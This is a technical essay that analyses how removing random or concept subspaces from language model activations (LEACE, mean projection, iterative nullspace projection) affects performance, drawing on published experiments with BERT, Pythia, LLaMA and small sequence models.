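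Testing strengths above 1 can help show whether removal does harm by destroying information or by displacing the activations. Removal at strength α multiplies the component along each removed direction by 1 − α, so it destroys information only when α is exactly 1. At α = 2, the component has its original size but the opposite sign, so a later layer could in principle recover it by flipping the sign back. However, the squared displacement is four times as large as at α = 1. The harm should therefore be much greater at α = 2 than at α = 1 if displacement causes the damage, but milder if lost information does, provided that later layers can undo the flip, which they haven't been trained to do.

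### The theorem about added vectors

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) contains the best-known published result on strength. In it, Wolf, Wies and colleagues analyse the effect of adding a steering vector of length r at several layers to change a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They measure the behaviour as the probability of aligned answers minus the probability of misaligned ones, and helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an ordinary question.

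If the added vectors shift the final activation in a direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers, the behaviour score is at least a hyperbolic tangent function of r. This curve is close to a straight line in the middle and levels off as the score approaches 1. For helpfulness, they prove an upper bound. With P₀ the original probability of the correct answer, and c a measure of how fast the noise from steering grows with r, the bound is

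P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·b·(1 + c²r²/2))

where b is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the question. Near r = 0 the bound falls in proportion to r².

Steering changes the score of each candidate token by the dot product of that token's output direction with the shift in the final activation. Wolf and colleagues make the crucial assumption that, for a question unrelated to the steered behaviour, these changes are random draws from one distribution for all the most likely tokens, so they don't systematically favour or penalise the correct one. They also assume that the shift grows linearly with r, which is reasonable for short vectors.

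The loss grows roughly with the square of the noise because scores enter the probabilities through exponentials. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.1 each, and noise raises one wrong answer's score by x relative to the correct one while lowering the other's by x. The first wrong answer gains more weight than the second loses, so the correct answer's probability falls to 0.780 at x = 0.5 and to 0.722 at x = 1. Doubling the noise therefore increases the loss from 0.020 to 0.078, almost four times as much.

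On a single question, noise can also help or hurt the correct answer in direct proportion to r, for example by lowering the scores of both competing answers. If the noise isn't biased towards or against the correct answer, these effects cancel over many questions and the quadratic loss remains. The theorem covers only questions where the correct token is neither the most nor the least favoured of the T likeliest tokens. The probability of this is 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten tokens and 50% for four-way multiple choice.

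The bound is also loose. With P₀ = 0.8 and b = 0.25, it starts at 0.94, well above the true value, so it doesn't rule out zero loss at small r. The averaged-noise argument is a better reason than the formal bound to expect a quadratic decline.

Most of this reasoning should carry over to projection, though Wolf and colleagues' proof covers only added vectors. The proof uses the change in the final activation and doesn't depend on what caused it. Projecting out a subspace at strength α displaces an activation by an amount proportional to α, and if the final activation also shifts in proportion to α, the bound becomes quadratic in α.

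The noise assumption is harder to defend for a projection than for a steering vector, which is unrelated to the question, because a projection deletes part of the activation that the model was about to use for its answer. Removing a random subspace shrinks the whole activation by a fraction k/d on average, which the rescaling before the next block can largely undo, and the remaining effect resembles noise. But a concept subspace might contain information that the unrelated task depends on. Removing it would then systematically lower the correct answer's score, and the loss would be linear in α from the start instead of quadratic.

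Unlike steering, projection affects some prompts more than others, because it leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component in the subspace. A longer steering vector keeps moving the behaviour towards the desired extreme, whereas projection brings the concept's reading to zero at α = 1 and makes it negative only at a larger α.

### One layer or many

The removed share for a random subspace is k/d at any depth. When someone edits a single layer, the choice of layer matters because later layers can write the concept back into the stream and can shrink or amplify the error that the removal caused.

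Hänni and colleagues show how interference could either grow or be corrected in a network that computes logical functions of features in superposition. Each layer's interference feeds into the next, and in their simplest construction the error may grow exponentially with depth. They prevent this by inserting correction layers, which output the same features with much less interference. The proof guarantees this only when the incoming interference is small enough, at most 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. It also assumes very wide networks and sparse features that are either on or off, so it shows that correction is possible, but not that language models do it.

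*Circuits in Superposition 2* describes how correction might fail. Noise from the active circuits leaks into the inactive ones. If the noise stays within the inactive circuits' tolerance, their neurons stay off and pass little of it on. If it exceeds their tolerance, each layer could multiply the error by about the square root of the ratio of all circuit neurons to the network's width. If that ratio is 100, the error could grow about tenfold per layer.

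Small differences in how much each layer shrinks or enlarges an error compound over many layers. Suppose an edit at each of 32 layers adds an error of 1% of the signal. If every layer halves the error it receives, the final error is 2%. If every layer passes it on unchanged, the final error is 32%, and if every layer enlarges it by 10%, the final error is about 200%. This suggests that a small removal should do less harm early in the model than late, because more layers remain to correct it, and that a large removal should do more harm early. Earlier work cited by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fits the prediction for small removals, since it found more pronounced plateaus when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement.

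Many methods remove directions at every layer. If the subspace is the same at every layer, the removed share does not accumulate, because each repeated projection removes only what layers have written into those directions since the previous one. The model then works throughout as if its width were d − k.

The outcome is very different if each layer gets its own subspace. A vector written early passes through one projection after another, and an independent random projection of rank k keeps an average of 1 − k/d of whatever squared length is left. After L layers, the surviving fraction is therefore

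(1 − k/d)^L

When k directions are removed at each layer of a model with width 4,096 and 32 layers, about 92% of the information written early survives for k = 10 and 45% for k = 100. Removing 100 directions at each layer therefore removes as much early information as removing about 2,240 directions once. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers, 85% survives for k = 10 and 19% for k = 100. Information written later passes through fewer projections, so more of it survives. If all layers of the 32-layer model wrote equal amounts, about 68% of the total would survive on average at k = 100.

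The formula above gives the loss in the extreme case, where the subspaces removed at different layers are independent and random. If a concept's directions are estimated separately at each layer, they will probably be similar in neighbouring layers, because the residual stream carries most of its contents forward unchanged. The total loss should therefore fall between k/d, the loss from a single removal, and the formula's value.

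All of this applies to edits of the stream itself. An edit can instead change only the copy of the stream that a block reads, with the block's output added to the unedited stream. Each block then lacks k directions, but the next block starts again from the full stream. With a new random subspace of rank 100 at each layer, block 32 still receives 97.6% of the squared length of information written at the start, compared with about 45% if the stream itself were edited. Mistakes can still build up in what the blocks write, because they compute their outputs from incomplete inputs. The formula doesn't describe this accumulation, which depends on whether the model corrects errors.

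### Predictions that experiments can contradict

| What varies | Prediction | Result that would contradict it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, if loss is smooth | Damage from random directions is proportional to k while k is far below d | The first directions cost almost nothing | Derived |
| Rank, if features have thresholds and ample margin | Damage starts flat, then grows faster than k | The first random directions cost as much as later ones | Derived; published plateaus point the same way |
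| Width | The same number of random directions does less harm in a wider model | Equal harm at equal k | Derived |
| Strength up to 1 | Half strength does about a quarter of the damage, or less with thresholds | Half strength does half the damage or more | Derived; published theorem for added vectors |
| Strength 2 instead of 1 | More harm, if displacement is the cause | Less harm | Derived |
| Subspaces across layers | A new random subspace at each layer does far more harm than one subspace used throughout | Similar harm at equal k | Derived |
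| Place of the edit | With a new subspace at each layer, editing only what blocks read does less harm than editing the stream | Equal or greater harm | Derived |

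## What happens when random subspaces are removed

Random subspaces give the cleanest test of the predictions about rank, because the directions are chosen without regard to any concept. Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional activation space takes away k/d of each feature's squared length on average, so any drop in performance comes from the number of directions removed. The test measures how much performance a model loses as it loses dimensions, but not whether its features overlap.

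To test the effect of removing random subspaces, a researcher draws k random vectors, projects their span out of the model's activations and measures how much performance drops. Several draws are better than one, since any single subspace may happen to contain something important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did an early version of this with image classifiers in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They switched off more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number switched off. But each unit is one of the network's own axes, so their curves don't show how much removing random directions would reduce accuracy.

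### A rank series from BERT

The longest series for a language model comes from a control experiment in *Amnesic Probing*. In that paper, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, and the version they used has 768-dimensional activations. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it in the final-layer activations, projected out the directions the classifier used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

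Each round removed as many directions as the property has classes, so the totals ranged from 22 to 738. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions each time. The table lists the six controls by the number of directions removed and compares each with the removal of the property itself. It also gives the KL divergence from the unedited model. Before any removal, accuracy was 94.0% or 94.1%, depending on the dataset.

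| Directions removed | Accuracy, random directions | KL, random directions | Property | Accuracy, property removed | KL, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 93.9% | 0.01 | End of a phrase | 94.3% | 0.01 |
| 36 | 93.8% | 0.01 | Start of a phrase | 94.2% | 0.01 |
| 133 | 92.6% | 0.08 | Named entities | 83.1% | 1.24 |
| 264 | 89.7% | 0.36 | Part of speech, 12 classes | 61.9% | 3.21 |
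| 585 | 56.5% | 4.61 | Part of speech, 45 classes | 12.3% | 7.63 |
| 738 | 12.3% | 8.11 | Grammatical relation | 7.1% | 8.53 |

Removing the first 133 random directions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in total, or about 0.01 points per direction. Between 585 and 738 directions, each additional removal lowered accuracy by about 0.29 points, more than 25 times as much. With 585 directions removed, the average feature has lost 76% of its squared length, but BERT still got more than half of the words right using the remaining 183 dimensions.

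In this setting, which Elazar and colleagues call unmasked, BERT sees the word it has to predict. This makes the task easier, because the final activation mainly has to identify a word that was in the input. They also ran a masked version, in which BERT has to predict a hidden word from its context. Its accuracy on that version was 57.0% before any edit, 54.6% after 240 random directions were removed, and 24.7% after 675 were removed.

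*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with new random draws. In the unmasked setting, removing 240 random directions reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 90.2%, which fits the earlier curve well. This 4.2% relative loss is almost the same as the 4.3% that Elazar and colleagues found at this rank in the masked setting. So at least at this rank, removing random directions did proportionally no more harm to the harder, masked task.

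At low rank, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report two separate random removals for each of three sizes:

- With 12 directions removed, accuracy was 94.05% and 93.95%.
- With 41 removed, it was 93.98% and 93.71%.
- With 45 removed, it was 93.85% and 94.01%.

Accuracy after removing two random subspaces of the same rank can differ by as much as 0.27 points, while the losses from the starting accuracy of 94.12% are between 0.07 and 0.41 points. With fewer than about 50 directions removed, accuracy is therefore too noisy to show whether the curve is flat or slopes gently.

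### KL divergence rises before accuracy falls

If loss is smooth, removing 264 and 585 directions should do 2 and 4.4 times as much harm as removing 133. In BERT, the drop in accuracy was 3.1 and 26 times as large as at 133. The threshold model from earlier, with 40 active features and thresholds that don't adjust to the weaker signal, predicted 3.3 and 23 times as many missed features.

I don't read much into how close those numbers are, because the 40 active features were only an illustration and missing a feature isn't the same as getting a word wrong. But the general shape, nearly flat and then steep, is clearly what we would expect from thresholds.

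The KL divergence gives a different picture at low rank. The masked results are the most useful here because they include more small removals. Combining both sets of experiments, the KL divergence from random removal was:

| Random directions removed | KL divergence, masked setting |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.01 |
| 35 | 0.02 |
| 41 | 0.03 |
| 45 | 0.04 |
| 52 | 0.04 |
| 95 | 0.10 |
| 240 | 0.45 and 0.49 |

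The divergence rises roughly in proportion to the number of directions removed, up to about 95, as the smooth account predicts, although rounding to two decimals hides finer detail. By 240 directions, it is nearly twice what a straight line through the value at 95 would give. There is no sign of an initial range where removing directions leaves the output unchanged.

Both patterns make sense because the edit takes place after the final layer, where only the part of the model that scores each word in the vocabulary remains. These scores change smoothly with the activation, so the probabilities start to shift as soon as anything is removed. Accuracy changes only when a wrong word scores higher than the right one, and the right word usually starts with the highest score by a wide margin.

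BERT's accuracy therefore stays flat because of the margin between candidate words. This doesn't show that later layers correct interference, because no layers follow the removal. Testing for correction requires removing directions in the middle of a network and checking whether the KL divergence stays near zero as the first few directions are removed.

### Whether the direction counts are right

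In the masked setting, Elazar and colleagues list 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than BERT's 768 dimensions. The number is 20 rounds times 41 classes, and it equals the rank only if all the directions are linearly independent.

In concept removal, the rank of the activations can fall by far less than the number of directions nominally removed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured this in the masked setting, where removing a nominal 240 directions lowered the rank by 210, removing 738 lowered it by 425, and removing 900 lowered it by 440.

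Random vectors don't have this problem, since any set of up to 768 of them is almost certain to be linearly independent. We can check this with another of their measurements, the average cosine between an activation and its edited version. If k random directions have been removed, the edited activation keeps (d − k)/d of the squared length, and the cosine should be √((d − k)/d).

| Random directions removed | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
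|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 41 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 240 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 738 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The agreement is almost exact, so the random removals do delete the stated number of dimensions, and BERT's activations lose length at the rate expected from the geometry.

The accuracy figures also support this. Three of the random removals are listed with more than 768 directions (820 in the original experiments, 779 and 900 in the repeat), and all three ended at an accuracy of exactly 4.67%. If nothing remains of the activation, BERT has to predict the same word everywhere, and 4.67% is presumably how often that word is correct.

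The comparison between random and concept removal is therefore unequal at high rank, because the random subspace can be much larger. In the repeat of the masked experiment, removing a nominal 738 directions left an accuracy of 9.2% if they were random and 17.0% if they came from classifiers for grammatical relations. The random removal deleted about 738 dimensions and the grammatical one only about 425, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that random directions matter more. In the first table, the same mismatch would make the property removals look less harmful relative to their controls than they were.

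The original directions may also not have been completely random. Elazar and colleagues say they drew the vectors from a uniform distribution, but they don't give its range. If the range was symmetric around zero, the subspaces were effectively random. If it ran from 0 to 1, every vector had about three quarters of its squared length along one fixed direction, the one in which all entries are equal. Removing 22 such vectors would delete over 98% of that direction every time, along with about 21 random ones. This probably doesn't matter much, since removing 22 directions hardly changed BERT's output.

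### The same rank costs far more on some tasks

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, provides a wider comparison, with random controls on three artificial tasks:

- Parity: the model reads a string of zeros and ones, and says at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: the model reads a sequence of ways to rearrange three objects, and tracks which of the six possible orders they are in.
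- Bracket depth: the model reads a sequence of two types of brackets, and tracks how many are currently open, up to ten.

Jiang trained a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU on each task, all with four layers and a width of 128. All but the transformer process sequences by updating a running memory. Jiang removed directions from each model at the earliest layer where a probe could read the answer about as well as at any other layer. As a control, Jiang removed a random subspace of the same size at the same layer.

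Relative loss measures harm as the drop in accuracy divided by the gap between the original accuracy and chance. A relative loss of 100% means accuracy has fallen to chance. The table shows the relative loss from removing random subspaces, averaged over four training runs.

| Model | Bracket depth, 32 directions | Bracket depth, 100 directions | Permutations, 77–100 directions | Parity, 66–100 directions |
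|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.8% | 58.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 3.2% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.0% | 35.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 28.1% | 63.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 14.0% | 64.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The rank of the removed subspace and the width of the model aren't enough to predict the damage. When Jiang removed 100 of the LSTM's 128 dimensions, its performance fell by nearly two thirds on bracket depth but didn't measurably fall on parity.

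In the bracket results, going from 32 to 100 directions roughly triples the rank, but the relative loss grew about 15 times in the transformer, 10 times in Mamba and 35 times in Mamba-2. This fits thresholds much better than a straight line. In the GRU, the loss grew 4.6 times. In the LSTM it only about doubled, which is less than proportional, but the loss at 32 directions varied a lot between training runs (28% ± 22).

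Parity could be so robust because there is a large margin between its two possible answers. A model that tracks parity can store the answer as a large positive or negative value, and shrinking that value and adding some noise rarely changes its sign. A model that tracks bracket depth has to distinguish eleven levels, so neighbouring levels may be close together. However, the number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, because the permutation task has six and still lost at most 3.9%.

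The choice of layer is another possible explanation. Jiang removed directions from the last of the four layers in nearly all of the parity and permutation models, but from the first, second or third layer in the bracket models. That fits the prediction that a large removal does more harm early in a model than late.

The one exception among the parity models fits this explanation. One of the four GRUs already had parity fully readable at the first layer, so Jiang's rule would have placed the cut there. The reported loss for the GRUs, 2.4% with a standard deviation of 4.8, is what we'd see if one run lost about 10% and the other three lost nothing. Jiang doesn't list the runs separately, so we can't be sure that this GRU was the one with the loss.

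### Pretrained models of width 768

Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer with 12 layers) and Mamba-130M (24 layers), on parity and bracket depth. Both have a width of 768, the same as BERT, and the limit was 256 directions, a third of the space.

| Model | Task | Layers edited (counting from 0) | Average number of directions removed | Relative loss, random subspace |
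|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 9–11 | 140 | 2.4% ± 1.5 |
| Pythia-160M | Bracket depth | 6–10 | 256 | 41.8% ± 14.9 |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 22–23 | 255 | 1.3% ± 1.2 |
| Mamba-130M | Bracket depth | 20–23 | 256 | 10.3% ± 9.1 |

The Pythia comparison is not quite at equal rank. Jiang's discussion describes both removals as covering 256 directions, but the detailed results give an average of 140 for parity (standard deviation 78). The removals for bracket depth were also generally at earlier layers. Some of the difference between 2.4% and 41.8% must come from removing more directions, and some may come from removing them at earlier layers.

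Mamba-130M is a fairer test because the ranks are nearly identical and the layers largely overlap. Bracket depth still lost about eight times as much as parity. There were only four runs per task, and the standard deviation was nearly as large as the bracket loss, so I take this as decent evidence that the task matters, but not as a good estimate of how much.

Pythia's result also suggests that BERT's robustness is unusual. Removing 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced its word accuracy by about 5%, whereas removing 256 of Pythia's reduced its performance on brackets by over 40%. BERT had nothing left to compute after the edit, while Pythia still had up to five layers to run.

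### Small random subspaces are not always harmless

So far, removing the first few random directions has done almost no harm, but Jiang's results include some clear exceptions. In a separate experiment on the pretrained models, Jiang removed random subspaces of at most ten directions at each layer in turn. For bracket depth, where the subspace had ten directions, the relative loss at the worst layer was 12.9% in Pythia-160M and 16.3% in Mamba-130M. On parity, removing a single random direction caused a 2.4% loss in Mamba-130M at its worst layer.

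Removing ten random directions at this width removes an average of 1.3% of each feature's squared length. Weaker features alone can't easily explain a loss ten times as large, so the model must be unusually sensitive to small changes at those layers. These losses are the maxima over 12 or 24 layers, so they overstate the typical loss, but they show that removing ten random directions can sometimes do serious harm at a single layer.

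The transformer of width 64 in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* is another exception. It lost substantial accuracy after just two to eight random directions were removed. Those directions made up a larger share of the space, between 3% and 12.5%, but Jiang's transformer of width 128 lost only 3.8% on bracket depth after a quarter of its space was removed. Two small transformers that both process brackets can therefore differ greatly in how much random removal they tolerate.

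Jiang's small-subspace results also allow a rough check on how width affects damage. The worst-layer loss from removing ten random directions was 9.4% for Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024, and 12.9% for Pythia-160M, which has a width of 768. If damage is proportional to k/d, the wider model should lose 75% as much, and it lost 73%. The wider model's smaller loss is what the geometry predicts, but the close match may well be a coincidence, because this is only one pair of models and they also differ in depth.

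### Random directions with matching variance

Removing a random direction may be harmless because the activations barely vary along it. If a model's activations vary mainly along a few axes, they will vary little along most random directions but may vary a lot along a direction found by a probe. In that case, a fair control for removing a single probe direction should match the amount of variance removed as well as the number of directions.

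Jiang tested this by drawing 10,000 random directions for each case and keeping the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, aiming for a match within 20%. Across all 32 combinations of task, model and training run, removing one of these directions reduced performance by at most 0.4% on average. In the four pairs of task and model that Jiang reports in detail, removing the probe's direction did more harm than removing any of the 200 random ones. This suggests that the harm depends on which direction the removed variance lies along, and that removing variance is not harmful in itself.

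The random directions probably matched the variance of the probe directions less closely than the word "matching" suggests. Jiang reports that most probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as a typical random direction, and few random directions could carry that much. Even if all the variance lay along one axis, which is the most favourable case, only about 16 in 10,000 random directions would carry more than ten times the average. Jiang's procedure widened the accepted range whenever fewer than 200 directions qualified, so many of the controls may have carried much less variance than the direction they were meant to match.

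A stricter control would build directions with the right variance instead of relying on chance to produce them. For example, it could mix a high-variance axis with a low-variance one. But these directions would not be random in the usual sense, and removing them might do harm because of the high-variance axis they contain.

### Where a concept subspace differs from a random one

Removing a concept subspace can displace the activations much further than a random control that removes the same number of directions. One method that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested removes one direction per class, based on the average activation of each class. When it removed 45 directions for part of speech in the masked setting, the average cosine similarity between the original and edited activations was 0.78. About 39% of the squared length was therefore gone, compared with 6% for 45 random directions.

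A random subspace would need about 300 directions to displace the activations that far, and removing that many would probably still do much less harm. Removing the 45 part-of-speech directions lowered accuracy by 22.8 points, while removing 240 random ones lowered it by only 2.7. So in this case, neither the number of directions removed nor the size of the displacement accounts for most of the damage. Much of that damage may be the intended effect of the removal rather than harm to unrelated capabilities, because word prediction depends on part of speech.

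Removing a concept subspace could also do less harm than removing a random subspace of the same size, if the concept subspace consists mostly of directions that the rest of the model hardly uses. When Elazar and colleagues removed the directions for the start and end of phrases, BERT's accuracy in the unmasked setting rose by 0.2 and 0.3 points, while the random controls lowered it by about the same amount. These differences are tiny, and the repeat experiment suggests that a new random draw could change them.

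When only a few directions are removed, the random control is often uninformative. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes experiments on versions of BERT and RoBERTa that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a few random directions from the final activation consistently had no effect. But in most of the models, removing the directions that a probe had found for the correct answer also had no effect, even though performance obviously depends on the answer. When both removals leave performance unchanged, the model may not use the concept, or the removal may just have been too small to matter.

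## What happens when concept subspaces are removed

The number of directions removed does not by itself explain the damage. In several large language models, removing the directions that carry part of speech did more than a hundred times as much damage as removing the same number of random directions. In a small transformer trained on brackets, removing the concept directions did almost no damage, while removing random ones did serious harm. The damage also depends on how researchers estimate the directions and on what the edit leaves in their place.

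### The fewest directions that remove a concept

Suppose a concept sorts tokens into c classes, such as nouns and verbs. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because the usual training losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If all the classes share one mean, the classifier does no better than if every activation equaled that mean, in which case it would make the same guess for every token.

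To make the class means equal, an edit has to delete every direction in which a class mean differs from the overall mean. With c classes there are c such differences, but they sum to zero when weighted by class frequency, so the last one follows from the others and together they span at most c − 1 dimensions. The edit therefore removes one direction for a yes-or-no concept and at most 17 for a set of 18 parts of speech.

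Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) deletes only the directions that are linearly correlated with the concept. This guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept, though a nonlinear one might. The guarantee is exact only for data with the same statistics as the sample used to fit the edit.

### What the edit leaves in their place

LEACE uses an oblique projection, which replaces the activation's component along the deleted directions with a prediction from the rest of the activation. The orthogonal projections described so far set that component to zero.

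Belrose and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. Let a be an unrelated feature and z the concept, each independently equal to +1 or −1 at random, and let the activation be (a, a + z). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so erasing z requires removing the direction of the second axis. An orthogonal projection gives (a, 0), an average squared distance of 2 from the original activation. The oblique projection gives (a, a), an average squared distance of only 1. Neither result depends on z, but a later layer that reads a from the second coordinate can still do so after the oblique projection, whereas the orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to 0.

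In general, the edit is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

where m is the mean activation. W rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the concept directions in the rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits with a constant offset that give the guarantee, this one moves the activations least in mean squared distance.

The two kinds of projection also preserve the same information when they delete the same subspace, because a fixed linear map converts either result into the other, as with (a, 0) and (a, a). Any difference in harm must therefore come from how later layers respond to the edited activation, which the rank and the removed share don't measure.

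An oblique projection can make activations longer, as in the example, where it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). In early experiments, Belrose and colleagues found that activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance.

### Part of speech at every layer

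Belrose and colleagues then removed part-of-speech information from the copy of the residual stream that each transformer block reads, in seven language models. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. For comparison, they used spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that orthogonally projects out the directions correlated with the concept. As a control, they projected out a random subspace of the same rank, with the same subspace at all layers and a new one for each batch of text.

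The table shows the cross-entropy in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model | Width | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5,120 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 6,656 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
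| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 5,120 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Random removal does less damage in wider models, as the geometry predicts. In the Pythia models, the damage falls from 0.09 bits at width 768 to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 bits in the three wider models. If it were inversely proportional to width, those three figures would be about 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, close to the measured values. Width can't be the only factor, though, because LLaMA 7B is as wide as Pythia 6.9B and shows no measurable damage.

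By contrast, removing the concept with LEACE adds 1.04 bits in the smallest LLaMA model and 1.34 in the largest, and it adds more in the two large Pythia models than in the two small ones. The removed directions make up a smaller fraction of the space in a wider model, but the model may depend on them just as much or more.

Similar removals also differ widely in the damage they do. In LLaMA 7B, SAL adds 2.55 bits, about two and a half times as much as LEACE. Both methods delete the same subspace at the first edited layer, but the subspaces can differ at later layers because each method is fitted to activations that its own earlier edits have changed. SAL also removes the average activation along the deleted directions, which LEACE keeps, so part of SAL's extra damage may come from a constant shift unrelated to telling parts of speech apart.

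### How much of the loss is collateral

Word prediction depends on part of speech, so some of the added loss is what a successful removal ought to cause.

Comparing SAL with LEACE gives a rough lower limit on the harm that doesn't come from losing the concept. Both methods remove all linearly available information about part of speech, so any loss SAL adds beyond LEACE is hard to attribute to the missing concept. In LLaMA 7B, this extra loss is 1.51 of the 2.55 bits SAL adds, or 59%. In Pythia 160M, it is 28%. Belrose and colleagues also conclude that using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

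LEACE also does damage beyond removing information. A predictor that used only token frequencies would score 2.90 bits per byte on the LLaMA text and 2.66 on the Pythia text. Losing information about the context can't explain a score worse than this, because a predictor that made good use of the remaining information could do at least this well from token frequencies alone. Yet three of the four Pythia models score worse than this baseline under LEACE, and all seven models do under SAL. Pythia 6.9B under LEACE scores 0.91 bits per byte above the baseline, which is almost a third of its total increase. Later layers must be processing the edited activations badly because they are unlike any that occurred in training.

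The loss can be much smaller when the task depends less on the concept. Belrose and colleagues also removed gender, by erasing a single direction, from BERT's final-layer activations for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%. Some of this loss may be intended, since gender and profession were correlated in the data.

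### Why later directions cost more than they remove

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection on BERT, repeatedly training a classifier and projecting out its directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Null It Out* because a new classifier can often recover the concept after one projection. They proved that each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so every round removes new dimensions.

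In the two-dimensional example, the activation was (a, a + z), so the best classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives z exactly. Projecting out that direction, (−1, 1), leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to 2a + z. This component still contains some information about the concept, and a new classifier gets 75% of cases right. A second round removes this direction too, which erases a along with the rest of z. Removing the difference between the class means would have deleted only one direction and kept a intact.

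The first classifier used the first coordinate to cancel out a. This helped it classify, but it made its direction differ from the one separating the class means. The same thing can happen with classifiers in real models whenever an unrelated feature varies along the concept's direction.

Suppose removing each direction halves the squared distance between the class means. About 3% of it remains after five directions and 0.1% after ten, so the tenth direction removes only about 0.1% of the original squared distance. But if unrelated features are spread evenly, the tenth direction still removes about as much from them as the first did, an average of 1/d of each feature.

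Estimation error makes this worse because, once most of the concept has been removed, a classifier mostly fits chance patterns in its training sample. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe the later projections as increasingly random.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed projecting out the difference between the class means. They found that one such projection makes a two-class concept linearly inseparable and changes the overall space less than the iterative method does. With more than two classes, their method uses one direction per class.

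### A direct comparison in BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment and compared all three methods. They also ran a restoration test, in which they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and measured accuracy again. If the removal deleted only that property, the labels should restore accuracy.

The table covers the unmasked setting, where accuracy started at 94.1%.

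| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after removal | Random control | Accuracy with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | Iterative | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | Iterative | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
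| Part of speech, 45 classes | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Iterative | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Dependency labels give each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Iterative projection nominally removed 779 directions and lowered the measured rank of the activations by 629, which is still far more than the other two methods removed. A probe for dependency labels started at about 75% accuracy and dropped to 9.7% after iterative projection and to 14.3% after either of the other methods. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 11.4%. Removing the extra directions lowered the probe's accuracy by less than five more points than the other methods did, but it lowered the model's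 word accuracy by more than 70 points.

Mean projection and LEACE delete essentially the same subspace, because both target the differences between class means. Yet for dependency labels, mean projection caused a 14.6-point drop and LEACE a 7.3-point drop. Both edits came after the last layer, so no later layer could have amplified the difference.

The random controls lost at most 0.4 points, so rank explains almost none of the damage these two methods do. With iterative projection, rank explains so much of the damage that the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the concept. For dependency labels and the finer parts of speech, the random control did more harm than the concept removal, though the random subspaces also had a higher true rank.

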